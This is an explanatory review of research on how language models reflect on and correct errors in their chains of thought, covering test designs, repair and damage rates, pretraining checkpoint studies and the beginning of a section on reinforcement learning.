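# When language models learn to correct their own reasoning: the roles of training, scale and architecture

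## What reflection is and how it is tested

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a problem. Sometimes a model writes that an earlier step was wrong and redoes it. Researchers disagree about when in training models start to do this, and about how often it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure.

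Take a small problem. A bakery makes 7 trays of 16 rolls and sells 45 rolls. How many are left? Suppose the chain of thought begins "7 trays of 16 rolls make 7 × 16 = 102 rolls". The product should be 112. The text might go on in any of these ways:

- "Selling 45 leaves 102 − 45 = 57. The answer is 57."
- "Wait, 7 × 16 isn't 102. It's 106, and 106 − 45 = 61. The answer is 61."
- "Wait, 7 × 10 is 70 and 7 × 6 is 42, so there are 112 rolls, and 112 − 45 = 67. The answer is 67."

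The correct answer is 67. A model that answers 57 has missed the error, and one that answers 61 has identified it but failed to fix it.

Reflection means examining earlier reasoning for mistakes and adjusting what follows, whether or not the final answer is right, so the continuations that reach 61 and 67 both count. Self-correction is narrower because the model must turn its own wrong answer into a right one. "Wait" is a reflection marker, a word or phrase that signals a second look, and the continuation that reaches 61 shows that a marker can appear without a correction. A model can also correct an error without a marker. For example, it could follow the faulty line with "112 − 45 = 67" and never mention the mistake. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) calls reflection explicit when the text identifies the error and implicit when the model recovers without mentioning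 it. The paper also distinguishes reflection on a model's own errors from situational reflection, where someone else wrote the faulty reasoning and placed it in the model's context.

Outside help also matters, because the model has less left to do if a calculator, a user or an answer key shows that 102 is wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model must rely on its own abilities, with no feedback, tools or hint that the answer is wrong.

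### Training stages and kinds of model

Most of the models in this debate are generative models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage of the same prediction task on selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The result is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, followed by 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle.

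A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen answers or reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Zero-RL skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, usually rewarding only a correct final answer. It is the cleanest setting for studying what reward alone can produce, although the base model's pretraining or mid-training data may already contain many examples of written reflection.

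To find out when a model gained an ability, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. The Olmo 3 developers released all of theirs, so outsiders can ask the model the same question before and after each stage. To compare checkpoints of different sizes, researchers estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 5.9 trillion tokens uses about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Mid-training on 100 billion tokens adds about 4 × 10²¹, less than 2% more. If an ability appears abruptly during mid-training, the content of the data is therefore a more likely cause than the amount of compute.

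Encoder models such as BERT, by contrast, read a whole text in both directions at once, learn by predicting hidden words, and output labels or numerical representations. An encoder might flag the 102 in the bakery problem as an error, but it cannot readily write the rest of the solution. Earlier comparisons between encoder and generative models were hard to interpret because the models differed in size and data as well as design. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of this difficulty by training pairs of encoder and generative models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with nearly the same recipe. The models in each pair differ in reading direction and prediction task. Masked diffusion models fall between the two kinds because they read in both directions but can write text, by filling in hidden positions over several passes.

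### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

To get from 102 to 67 on purpose, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and produce a better one. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested mistake finding separately from correction in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The leading models of the time could not reliably find mistakes even in objective, unambiguous cases, but they could correct their output when told where the mistake was.

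*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that a model can repair more of its wrong solutions than it flags as wrong. The test used 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, got 168 of them wrong. It flagged 137 of those solutions (82%) when asked whether each was correct, and repaired 45 (27%) when asked to check and fix them. Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model from Anthropic, flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions (10%) but repaired 43 (29%).

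When a model corrects an error it has not detected, it probably does so by solving the problem again and reaching a different answer, as Li suggests. This makes it hard to credit reflection with the correction, since a second attempt will sometimes succeed where the first failed even if the model never looks at its earlier work. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing revised answers with fresh ones. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, revision gave four of five models no significant advantage over simply answering again, and it made the fifth slightly worse. The researchers also told models that an answer was wrong, so that the models did not have to detect the error themselves. Some models then recovered more often than random reshuffling of the answers would predict and others less often, so neither detection nor correction is the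 bottleneck for every model.

Li's detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect an ability to spot errors or a tendency to call solutions wrong whether or not they are.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling a model where its mistake is helps the model correct it. Tyen and colleagues supplied the mistake's true location. Li supplied the model's own guess, and repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. Li concludes that such hints hurt every model tested, but repairs by the remaining model, DeepSeek-Chat, rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, though these numbers are very small. The safer reading is that a correct location helps and a bad guess can lead the model to look in the wrong place.

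### Four ways to test for reflection

#### Injecting an error

In an injected-error test, researchers put a deliberate mistake into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then corrupted that opening, for instance by shifting a decimal point or swapping an operator, and the original model continued from the corrupted text as though uninterrupted. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the corrupted opening used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model not specially trained as a reasoning model, first calculated a rate of $15 an hour, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the figure to $12.

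Llama, which had no reasoning training, did not reliably recover when the opening of its own reasoning was corrupted. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1, which had reasoning training, fell from 96.4% to 89.3%.

The great merit of the method is control. The researcher knows where the error is and can plant the same one for every checkpoint, including early ones that could hardly solve the problem unaided. It also allows a comparison with error-free text, which is what Li's detection test lacked. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, prepare two copies of each partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and record whether the model writes a reflection marker within the next two sentences. The hit rate is the share of faulty copies that draw a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct copies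 that do. From these they compute a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a model writes "wait" after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps. Its d′ is about 1.1. If further training raises those figures to 90% and 70%, the model catches more errors and writes "wait" far more often, but d′ falls to about 0.8: the word has become a poorer sign that anything is wrong.

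The method's weakness is that planted errors differ from the errors models make on their own. Silver and colleagues concede that their planted errors may be artificially easy to spot. The style of the planted text can also matter. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when it had written the corrupted opening itself, compared with 24.0% when another model had written it.

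Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The model objected when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim was in its own answer, it stopped without correcting it. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own text. The models had the knowledge to fix many of these errors but did not use it. However, when Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Injected errors mostly test whether a model uses what it knows, whereas many natural errors happen because the model lacks the knowledge to avoid them, so checking the answer again will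 not fix them.

#### Returning the model's own wrong answer with "Wait,"

To test whether a model can correct natural errors, researchers can collect the problems it got wrong, give its own reasoning back to it with "Wait," added at the end, and let it continue. Essential AI used this design alongside injected errors. In Tsui's experiments, appending "Wait" after an injected error shrank the gap between correcting the user's errors and correcting the model's own by 89.3%, with no further training. A success therefore shows that the model can recover when prompted, but not that it would have stopped to check its reasoning without the prompt.

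The test also returns only wrong answers to the model, so "Wait," can act as a hint that the answer is wrong. A model that changed its answer every time it saw the word would not be penalized, because the test counts only corrected errors and not right answers that the model changes to wrong ones. Returning some right answers in the same way would fix this.

#### Asking the model to review its answer

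In a review test, the model reviews its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review that answer, and then answer again with the review in context. In one prompt, they told the model to "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect" and report any serious problems. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. They attributed the gains reported in earlier work to the use of answer labels to stop the procedure as soon as the model was right, so that a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. With labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

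This is the closest of the four to a fair test of intrinsic self-correction, but the result depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Llama 2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K before review and 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round, depending on how the request was worded. Requests for review also suit base models poorly, because these models have not been trained to follow requests. That is one reason researchers who study pretraining prefer injected errors.

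#### Counting spontaneous revisions

The remaining approach is to look for revisions in what the model writes, without intervening. The simplest version counts marker words such as "wait", which Kou and colleagues report per 1,000 tokens. Counting words is easy and needs no judgement, but it measures vocabulary rather than revision. One model in their collection, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and opens sentences with "but" 98 times, so counting "wait" alone would make it seem that the model almost never reconsiders.

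Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, look at answers instead of words. They use a language model to find each point in a chain of thought where a candidate answer appears, and treat the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. They can then check whether the answer changed from wrong to right, changed from right to wrong, or stayed the same. This comes much closer to measuring correction, but it misses anything the model fixes before it reaches a first candidate. In the bakery problem, a model that caught the 102 immediately would show no wrong answer followed by a right one.

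A third method is to have a language model judge whether the reasoning changed course. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did this for more than a million traces and found such shifts in about 6.3% of them. Their judge agreed well with human raters. However, Kou and colleagues found that automated judges can reverse a trend that human labels show, so agreement on one set of texts is limited evidence that a judge will stay accurate as the texts change from checkpoint to checkpoint. Every count of spontaneous revisions is also observational. A model may well revise more on problems it finds hard, and revised solutions would then be wrong more often even if each revision helped a little.

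### What constant revision does to accuracy

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses these names. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an equivalent decomposition earlier, using the share of right answers that stay right instead of the damage rate.

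The effect on accuracy follows from counting. Write accuracy as a fraction of the questions. The wrong answers make up 1 − accuracy of the total, and revision repairs some of them, which adds (1 − accuracy) × repair rate. The right answers make up the rest, and revision spoils some of them, which takes away accuracy × damage rate. Hence:

accuracy change = (1 − accuracy) × repair rate − accuracy × damage rate

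A model with a repair rate of 0.4 and a damage rate of 0.1 can gain or lose accuracy by revising, depending on its starting accuracy. If it starts at 70%, revision adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and removes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, a gain of 5 points. If it starts at 90%, revision adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and removes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a loss of 5 points. The model is equally good at revising in both cases, and it breaks even at a starting accuracy of 80%.

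The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for correction to produce a net gain. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition: the repair rate must exceed the damage rate multiplied by accuracy / (1 − accuracy). The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will become less accurate even if it repairs every mistake.

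Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports this effect in real models. Both models below had a repair rate of 35.0%, but only the one that did less damage lost accuracy.

| Model and test | First-answer accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

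The first-answer accuracy of 17.4% looks suspiciously low, because Yang and colleagues measured the older Llama 3 8B at 71.0% on GSM8K. Some of the apparent self-correction may come from answers that the grading program could not read the first time, a problem that Chen and colleagues document.

The change in a model's accuracy after revision is a poor measure of its skill at revising, because the change also depends on starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that revision raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.0% to 78.1% and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. If Llama's repair and damage rates (44.9% and 8.3%) were applied at GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy, the formula would give a loss of about 5 points. GPT-4 Turbo's rates (23.9% and 3.2%) at Llama's starting accuracy would give a gain of nearly 5. These calculations hold the rates fixed, which would not happen in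 practice, since the few questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably harder to repair.

A reader also cannot recover the two rates from the accuracies alone. Reitich illustrates this with GPT-4's result from Huang and colleagues, in which the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after revision. Revision must have spoiled eight more answers than it corrected, but the totals don't show whether it corrected none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, corrected all nine and spoiled 17, or did something in between.

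### Four views of where reflection comes from

Researchers hold four main views on where reflection comes from and whether it works, and each view rests largely on the tests that suit it. Essential AI argues that reflection grows gradually with pretraining compute, based on tests that inject errors into the reasoning or give the model back its wrong answers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning creates reflection, after reflective phrases became more common during a zero-RL run. Kou and colleagues, who tracked the word "wait" across training checkpoints, argue that reflection comes from worked reasoning in mid-training or fine-tuning data. Kang and colleagues, who tracked successive answers, argue that written reflection seldom corrects anything.

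## The case that reflection grows during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tests whether models reflect during pretraining, which they should do very little if reinforcement learning creates reflection. Researchers at Essential AI gave faulty reasoning to models trained only to predict text and counted how often they still reached the right answer. The models did so occasionally even very early in training, and more often as training went on.

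Reflection could plausibly grow during pretraining because people often correct themselves in forum threads and worked solutions, and a model that predicts such text well must sometimes predict a correction. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model use an ability it already has. Essential AI did not trace which texts teach the ability, and its researchers were surprised to see so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web data.

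### How Essential AI tested unfinished models

The models were 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. Nineteen came from the model with 7 billion parameters (7B), ten from the 13B model and eleven from the 32B model. They had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6.1 trillion tokens. All 40 date from the first stage of pretraining, before the developers switched to mid-training data, so neither that data nor later fine-tuning can explain the results.

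The checkpoints cover a wide range of training compute. Essential AI cites the 7B model at 198 billion tokens as one that already reflects in mathematics, code and logic. By then its training had used about 8.3 × 10²¹ operations (6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (198 × 10⁹)). The 32B model at 4.8 trillion tokens had used about 9.2 × 10²³, or 111 times as many.

The researchers built their tests from six existing benchmarks:

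- GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems
- GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of the same problems
- two tasks from CruxEval, which shows a short Python function and asks either what it outputs or what input would give a certain output
- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle
- TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions

The researchers made two datasets from each benchmark. For the one that tests situational reflection, they took a correct chain of thought, had a stronger model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer, and added "Wait," at the end. The checkpoint then continued from there.

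The researchers made seven versions of every GSM8K problem by changing the starting number, altering the first or last calculation, adding a needless step near the start or at the end, or leaving out the first or last step. This gave 9,233 faulty solutions, and they dropped the 163 whose answer had not changed.

In one problem, a radiator costs $400 with 80% off, and a mechanic charges $50 an hour for three hours to install it. The planted solution included $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic but gave the total as $80. After pretraining on 353 billion tokens, the 7B model continued: "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then added the mechanic's $150 and reached the correct total of $230.

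The other dataset uses the section 1 test, which gives each checkpoint its own wrong solutions. To give every checkpoint of a given size the same problems, the researchers kept only the problems that all those checkpoints had failed. This left far fewer problems, between 41 and 988 per set, compared with 605 to 9,070 in the sets with planted errors.

To identify explicit reflection, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 a definition and a few examples, and asked it whether each output acknowledged and addressed an error. They checked its classifications against human labels for 360 outputs. Its precision (the share of flagged outputs that really were explicit reflection) was 0.95 to 1.00. Its recall (the share of real cases that it flagged) was 0.76 on one CruxEval task, 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.61 on TriviaQA. The classifier therefore undercounts explicit reflection. If it misses a case in which the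 model being tested also reached the right answer, that case counts as implicit reflection.

### Recovery from planted errors rises with compute

In 231 of the 240 pairings of six datasets with 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint solved at least one problem despite the planted error. All nine exceptions were on the CruxEval task of working out a function's input. When the errors were the models' own, the count was 154 of 240.

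This is a very low bar. A checkpoint needs only one right answer out of as many as 9,070, and some of the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles offer just two options, so a model that guessed would pass. The paper also reports that models showed some ability to correct themselves in about 64.2% of "task attempts". That figure is a share of pairs (154 of 240), and most individual attempts may well have failed.

The correlations are better evidence. Essential AI calculated the correlation between each measure and the logarithm of training compute. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

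| Dataset | Planted errors: accuracy | Planted errors: explicit reflection | Own errors: accuracy | Own errors: explicit reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, find the input | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, find the output | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
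| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

On problems with planted errors, accuracy rises with compute on every dataset, and most of the rise comes with explicit reflection. On GSM8K, compute correlates at 0.86 with the share of problems that a model solved while acknowledging an error, but at only 0.01 with the share it solved without acknowledging one.

Essential AI defines every right answer without an acknowledgement as implicit reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty text and solved the problem from scratch, or made a lucky guess. This probably makes reflection look more common than it is, but it cannot have produced the upward trend on GSM8K, because the implicit part is flat.

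It matters more on TriviaQA, where implicit accuracy does rise with compute (0.62). There, the planted text is a passage about a similar subject followed by a wrong answer, with no chain of thought to check. For a question about the name of Sherlock Holmes's housekeeper, one checkpoint was given a passage about the books and the answer "Sir Arthur Conan Doyle". Its response tentatively named Mrs Hudson instead. A model can make this correction by recalling the answer, and models learn more facts as they train.

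Some of the other planted errors are also easier to correct than they sound. If the error is an extra calculation after the final answer, the model can copy the right total from one line earlier. In one BIG-Bench Hard example, the planted solution already contained the words "Wait, I forgot to count the couch" before giving a total of 9. The 32B model repeated that it had forgotten the couch, answered 10, and got credit for explicit reflection.

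The bigger problem is that models also get better at mathematics during pretraining. If one checkpoint can solve 20% of the problems without planted errors and a later one can solve 60%, the later one will probably recover from more planted errors, even if it is no better at noticing them. The correlations do not separate the two kinds of improvement. Dividing each checkpoint's recovery rate by its ordinary accuracy would help.

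The planted sets also lack correct solutions for comparison, so explicit reflection may have grown partly because the models became more likely to object to whatever comes before "Wait,". But that tendency alone would not produce correct answers, which also became more common.

### The models' own errors are much harder

When the errors were the models' own, explicit reflection still rose with compute, with an average correlation of 0.72 across the six datasets. Accuracy rose much less reliably, with an average correlation of 0.36. With 40 independent points, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be chance, and both GSM8K (0.26) and TriviaQA (0.09) fall below that. The evidence is weaker still because the checkpoints come from only three training runs and so are not independent.

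On the CruxEval task of finding the input, the models began to point out their errors well before they could fix them. Essential AI reads this as a natural order of development. That interpretation is plausible, since detecting an error is only part of correcting it. But a model that had only learned that people object after "Wait," would produce the same pattern.

The choice of questions also makes the results hard to interpret. A question stays in the set only if every checkpoint of that size failed it, including the last and best. That removes the most interesting errors, which are those an early checkpoint makes on problems it can only just solve. The remaining problems are mostly too hard for the model, so a second look is unlikely to help. The weak correlations could therefore understate how much self-correction improves.

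The sets probably contain some bad questions too. For the 32B model, there were 68 GSM8K questions that no checkpoint answered correctly, compared with 50 in the cleaned-up version, so perhaps a quarter of the apparent failures were due to problems with the benchmark. With only 50 questions, each additional right answer raises accuracy by two percentage points.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one problem, the correct amount of water in a mixture of drinks after a spill is 15 liters. The 13B model first answered 14.67 because it treated the whole spilled liter as water. After "Wait," it wrote that 14.67 is not a whole number and rounded up to 15. The grading program marked this as correct, although the model never found its mistake.

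The gap between correcting planted errors and correcting the models' own fits other evidence. In section 1, Tsui's models corrected few natural errors even when a user appeared to have made them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tried to close the gap by inserting artificial errors into chains of thought and training models to recognize and correct them. The models learned to correct the artificial errors reliably but not their own, even though the artificial ones covered the same general range of mistakes. So the strong correlations for planted errors are not good evidence that models were learning to correct their own work at the same rate.

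### What the word "Wait," contributes

All of these results depend on the researchers writing "Wait," for the models to continue from. Models at this stage may hardly ever write the word unprompted. Kou and colleagues found that it was almost absent from OLMo 3's output until mid-training.

To see how much the prompt matters, Essential AI ran the GSM8K-Platinum test in two other ways. In one, nothing followed the faulty solution. In the other, the text ended with "Wait, I made a mistake", which tells the model outright that there is an error. Even with no prompt, models recovered more often as pretraining went on. With "Wait," alone, their accuracy was between the two extremes, and the researchers found that it fitted a simple mixture:

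accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of outputs that explicitly acknowledge an error after "Wait,". B is the accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and A is the implicit accuracy with no prompt.

Take an invented example with 1,000 problems. After "Wait,", a checkpoint acknowledges an error in 400 of them, so e is 0.4. If B is 60%, it gets 240 of those right. If A is 10%, it gets 60 of the other 600 right. Its accuracy is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Now suppose that a later checkpoint acknowledges an error in 700 cases, and A and B stay the same. It gets 420 + 30 = 450 right, or 45%. The whole improvement comes from acknowledging errors more often. (In the real experiment, A and B rose as well.)

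The researchers conclude that explicit reflection causes the improvement in accuracy. The experiment shows that adding the prompt improves accuracy, since everything else stays the same. It is weaker evidence that explicit reflection is the cause, because the model's own output determines which problems fall into the explicit group. If models acknowledged errors mainly on easy problems, that group would have high accuracy anyway. The good fit counts against this to some extent, because the phrase "Wait, I made a mistake" pushes the model to acknowledge an error on every problem, easy or hard, and accuracy was about the same.

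Another objection is that the word may not need to express doubt. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) tried many words on two small finished models, using Essential AI's altered GSM8K problems.

| Text after the faulty solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |
| "%" | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
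| "Additionally" | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |

After "Answer", the model immediately states a result, nearly always the same wrong one. Almost anything else, even a percent sign, works much better. "Additionally" expresses no doubt about what came before, yet it beat "Wait" on one model and nearly matched it on the other. "Then" reached 46.2% on Qwen2.5-3B. Tsui also found that adding "But" after a planted error in grade-school problems more than tripled average accuracy, to 61%.

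Much of the benefit of "Wait," may therefore come from giving the model room to write more before it answers. The scoring probably exaggerates this effect, because Chang and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favors long responses. The finding does not undermine the rise across checkpoints, since every checkpoint was given the same word, but it does make it less clear that the rise is due to reflection.

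### Trading training for longer answers

Essential AI also tested whether more pretraining lets a model correct errors with fewer words. They set target numbers of GSM8K-Platinum problems to solve and estimated the compute each 32B checkpoint needed to reach them as 2 × parameters × words generated. They added "Wait," twice to help the weaker checkpoints reach the same targets. Checkpoints with more training needed less compute to solve the same number of problems, although the researchers left one checkpoint out of the plot as an outlier.

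This is roughly what one would expect from any model that becomes more accurate, whether or not it gets better at reflecting. Shortening answers this way also takes a lot of training. Training a 32B model on another trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. Suppose this saves 300 words per answer, which is a generous estimate. Each answer then takes about 1.9 × 10¹³ fewer operations, so the model must produce ten billion answers before the savings equal the extra training. A company with a popular product might reach that number, but a research group would do better to let the model write more.

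### Whether the rise is gradual

Essential AI describes the improvement as steady, but a high correlation shows only that there was improvement, not whether it was gradual or sudden. An ability that was completely absent in the first half of a series of evenly spaced checkpoints and fully present in the second half would have a correlation of about 0.87 with position in the series. That is slightly higher than every correlation in the study except the 0.88 for explicit reflection on the models' own BIG-Bench Hard errors.

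Other results suggest a gradual rise. On five of the six planted-error datasets, every checkpoint solved at least one problem, including the 7B model after 38 billion tokens of training (about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations). Given the word "Wait," that checkpoint could already object that 42.6 is not a whole number. If occasional reflection has a threshold, these checkpoints had already passed it.

The results on the sixth dataset may not be evidence of a threshold, even though nine checkpoints solved none of its 605 problems. A model that recovers from one error in a thousand would have a 55% chance of solving none of them, so a smooth rise from a very low level would also begin with a run of zeros.

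The best evidence for a gradual change comes from a test that needs no prompt and no classifier. Essential AI took faulty reasoning and measured models' perplexity when it was followed by the wrong answer it leads to and when it was followed by the right one. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. It was lower with the wrong answer, as if consistency with the previous lines mattered more than correctness. This gap shrank over pretraining and almost disappeared in some 32B checkpoints, but even the best models never gave the right answer a higher probability, which may be why they still benefited from a prompt.

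The researchers suggest that a model may need to reach a threshold of reflection during pretraining before further training can turn it into a strong reasoner, but they did not test this.

The planted-error tests were also run on six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and the larger models recovered more often. This shows that the result is not peculiar to OLMo 2. However, these tests used only the finished model at each size, so they compare models by scale and cannot show when in training the ability appeared.

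### Recovery in models without reasoning training

Two other studies are often useful to this side of the debate because they find reflection in models without special training in reasoning. Silver and colleagues ran the corrupted-opening test from section 1 on seven models. Two of them, QwQ and R1, were marketed as reasoning models, and the other five had between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The team used both GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

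| Model | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, corrupted opening | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, corrupted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |

The study also reports normal accuracy, so we can allow for differences in mathematical ability. On GSM8K, the three smaller models kept 11% to 13% of their normal accuracy and the two larger ones kept 44% to 45%. Command R7B and Gemma 2 27B could solve around nine in ten of these problems but usually failed to recover from a single planted error, so being able to solve a problem is clearly not enough to recover from an error in it.

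The jump between 27B and 70B looks like an effect of size, but these models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. Silver and colleagues say that settling the question would require a comparison within one model family.

Some recoveries are also hard to classify. In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 498, and the task is to find their combined weight. The corrupted opening ended with "125 pounds - 498 pounds", and Gemma continued with "= 623 pounds", which is the right answer but makes the equation wrong. This counts as implicit correction, but Gemma may simply have produced the sum it would have produced anyway.

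Unlike the OLMo 2 checkpoints, all five models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The results show that models not marketed as reasoning models can recover from errors, but they do not show that the models learned to do so in pretraining.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, used a model without that complication. They gave the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B the MATH-500 problems and searched its solutions for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". Only 0.6% of its solutions contained one, compared with nearly all of those from a version of the model with reasoning training. They then cut off solutions from the reasoning-trained version just before the word "wait" and had the pretrained model continue them. It wrote a reflective word in 18.6% of cases.

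The researchers conclude that pretraining gives the model a hidden capacity for reflection. The increase is large, but they counted words and did not check whether there was an error to correct or whether the model corrected it. The increase may reflect imitation, because a pretrained model is very good at continuing text in the style it has just read, and this text came from a model that constantly writes "wait". In their printed example of spontaneous reflection, the model writes that it will reconsider a problem about a number sequence, but it ends with the answer 2 when the correct answer is 504.

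A second experiment gives stronger support. Zhu and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations just before "wait" and compared them with activations at similar points where no reflection followed. They then strengthened this difference while the model worked, without further training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%.

Its answers also doubled in length, from about 1,300 tokens to 2,700, but the extra length alone does not seem to explain the gain. When the researchers added "wait" to the model's answers to make it continue, it wrote almost 4,000 tokens and reached only 46.0%. The pretrained model evidently had some ability that it was not using, though the experiment does not show that this was error correction. Like the Qwen models that Essential AI tested, this was a finished model, so the ability could have come from any part of its pretraining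 data, including worked solutions added near the end.

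## The case that reinforcement learning creates reflection

Pretrained models can sometimes recover from an error when a researcher adds "Wait," to their output, but they rarely check their work unprompted. Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that reward teaches them to do so. A model tries many problems and earns a reward only when its final answer is right. Without needing examples of corrections, it gradually learns when to recheck its work and what to do next.

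### How a reward for right answers could teach revision

Take the bakery problem from section 1, where the product 7 × 16 should be 112 and the answer is 67. Suppose a model samples four solutions:

| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 112 immediately | 67 | 1 | +1 |
| Calculates 102 and carries on | 57 | 0 | −1 |
| Calculates 102, writes "Wait," and recalculates 112 | 67 | 1 | +1 |
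| Calculates 102, writes "Wait," and recalculates 106 | 61 | 0 | −1 |

The last column follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. GRPO compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Training then makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in other solutions less likely. It does this for the whole solution, because the reward doesn't indicate which step was responsible for the result.

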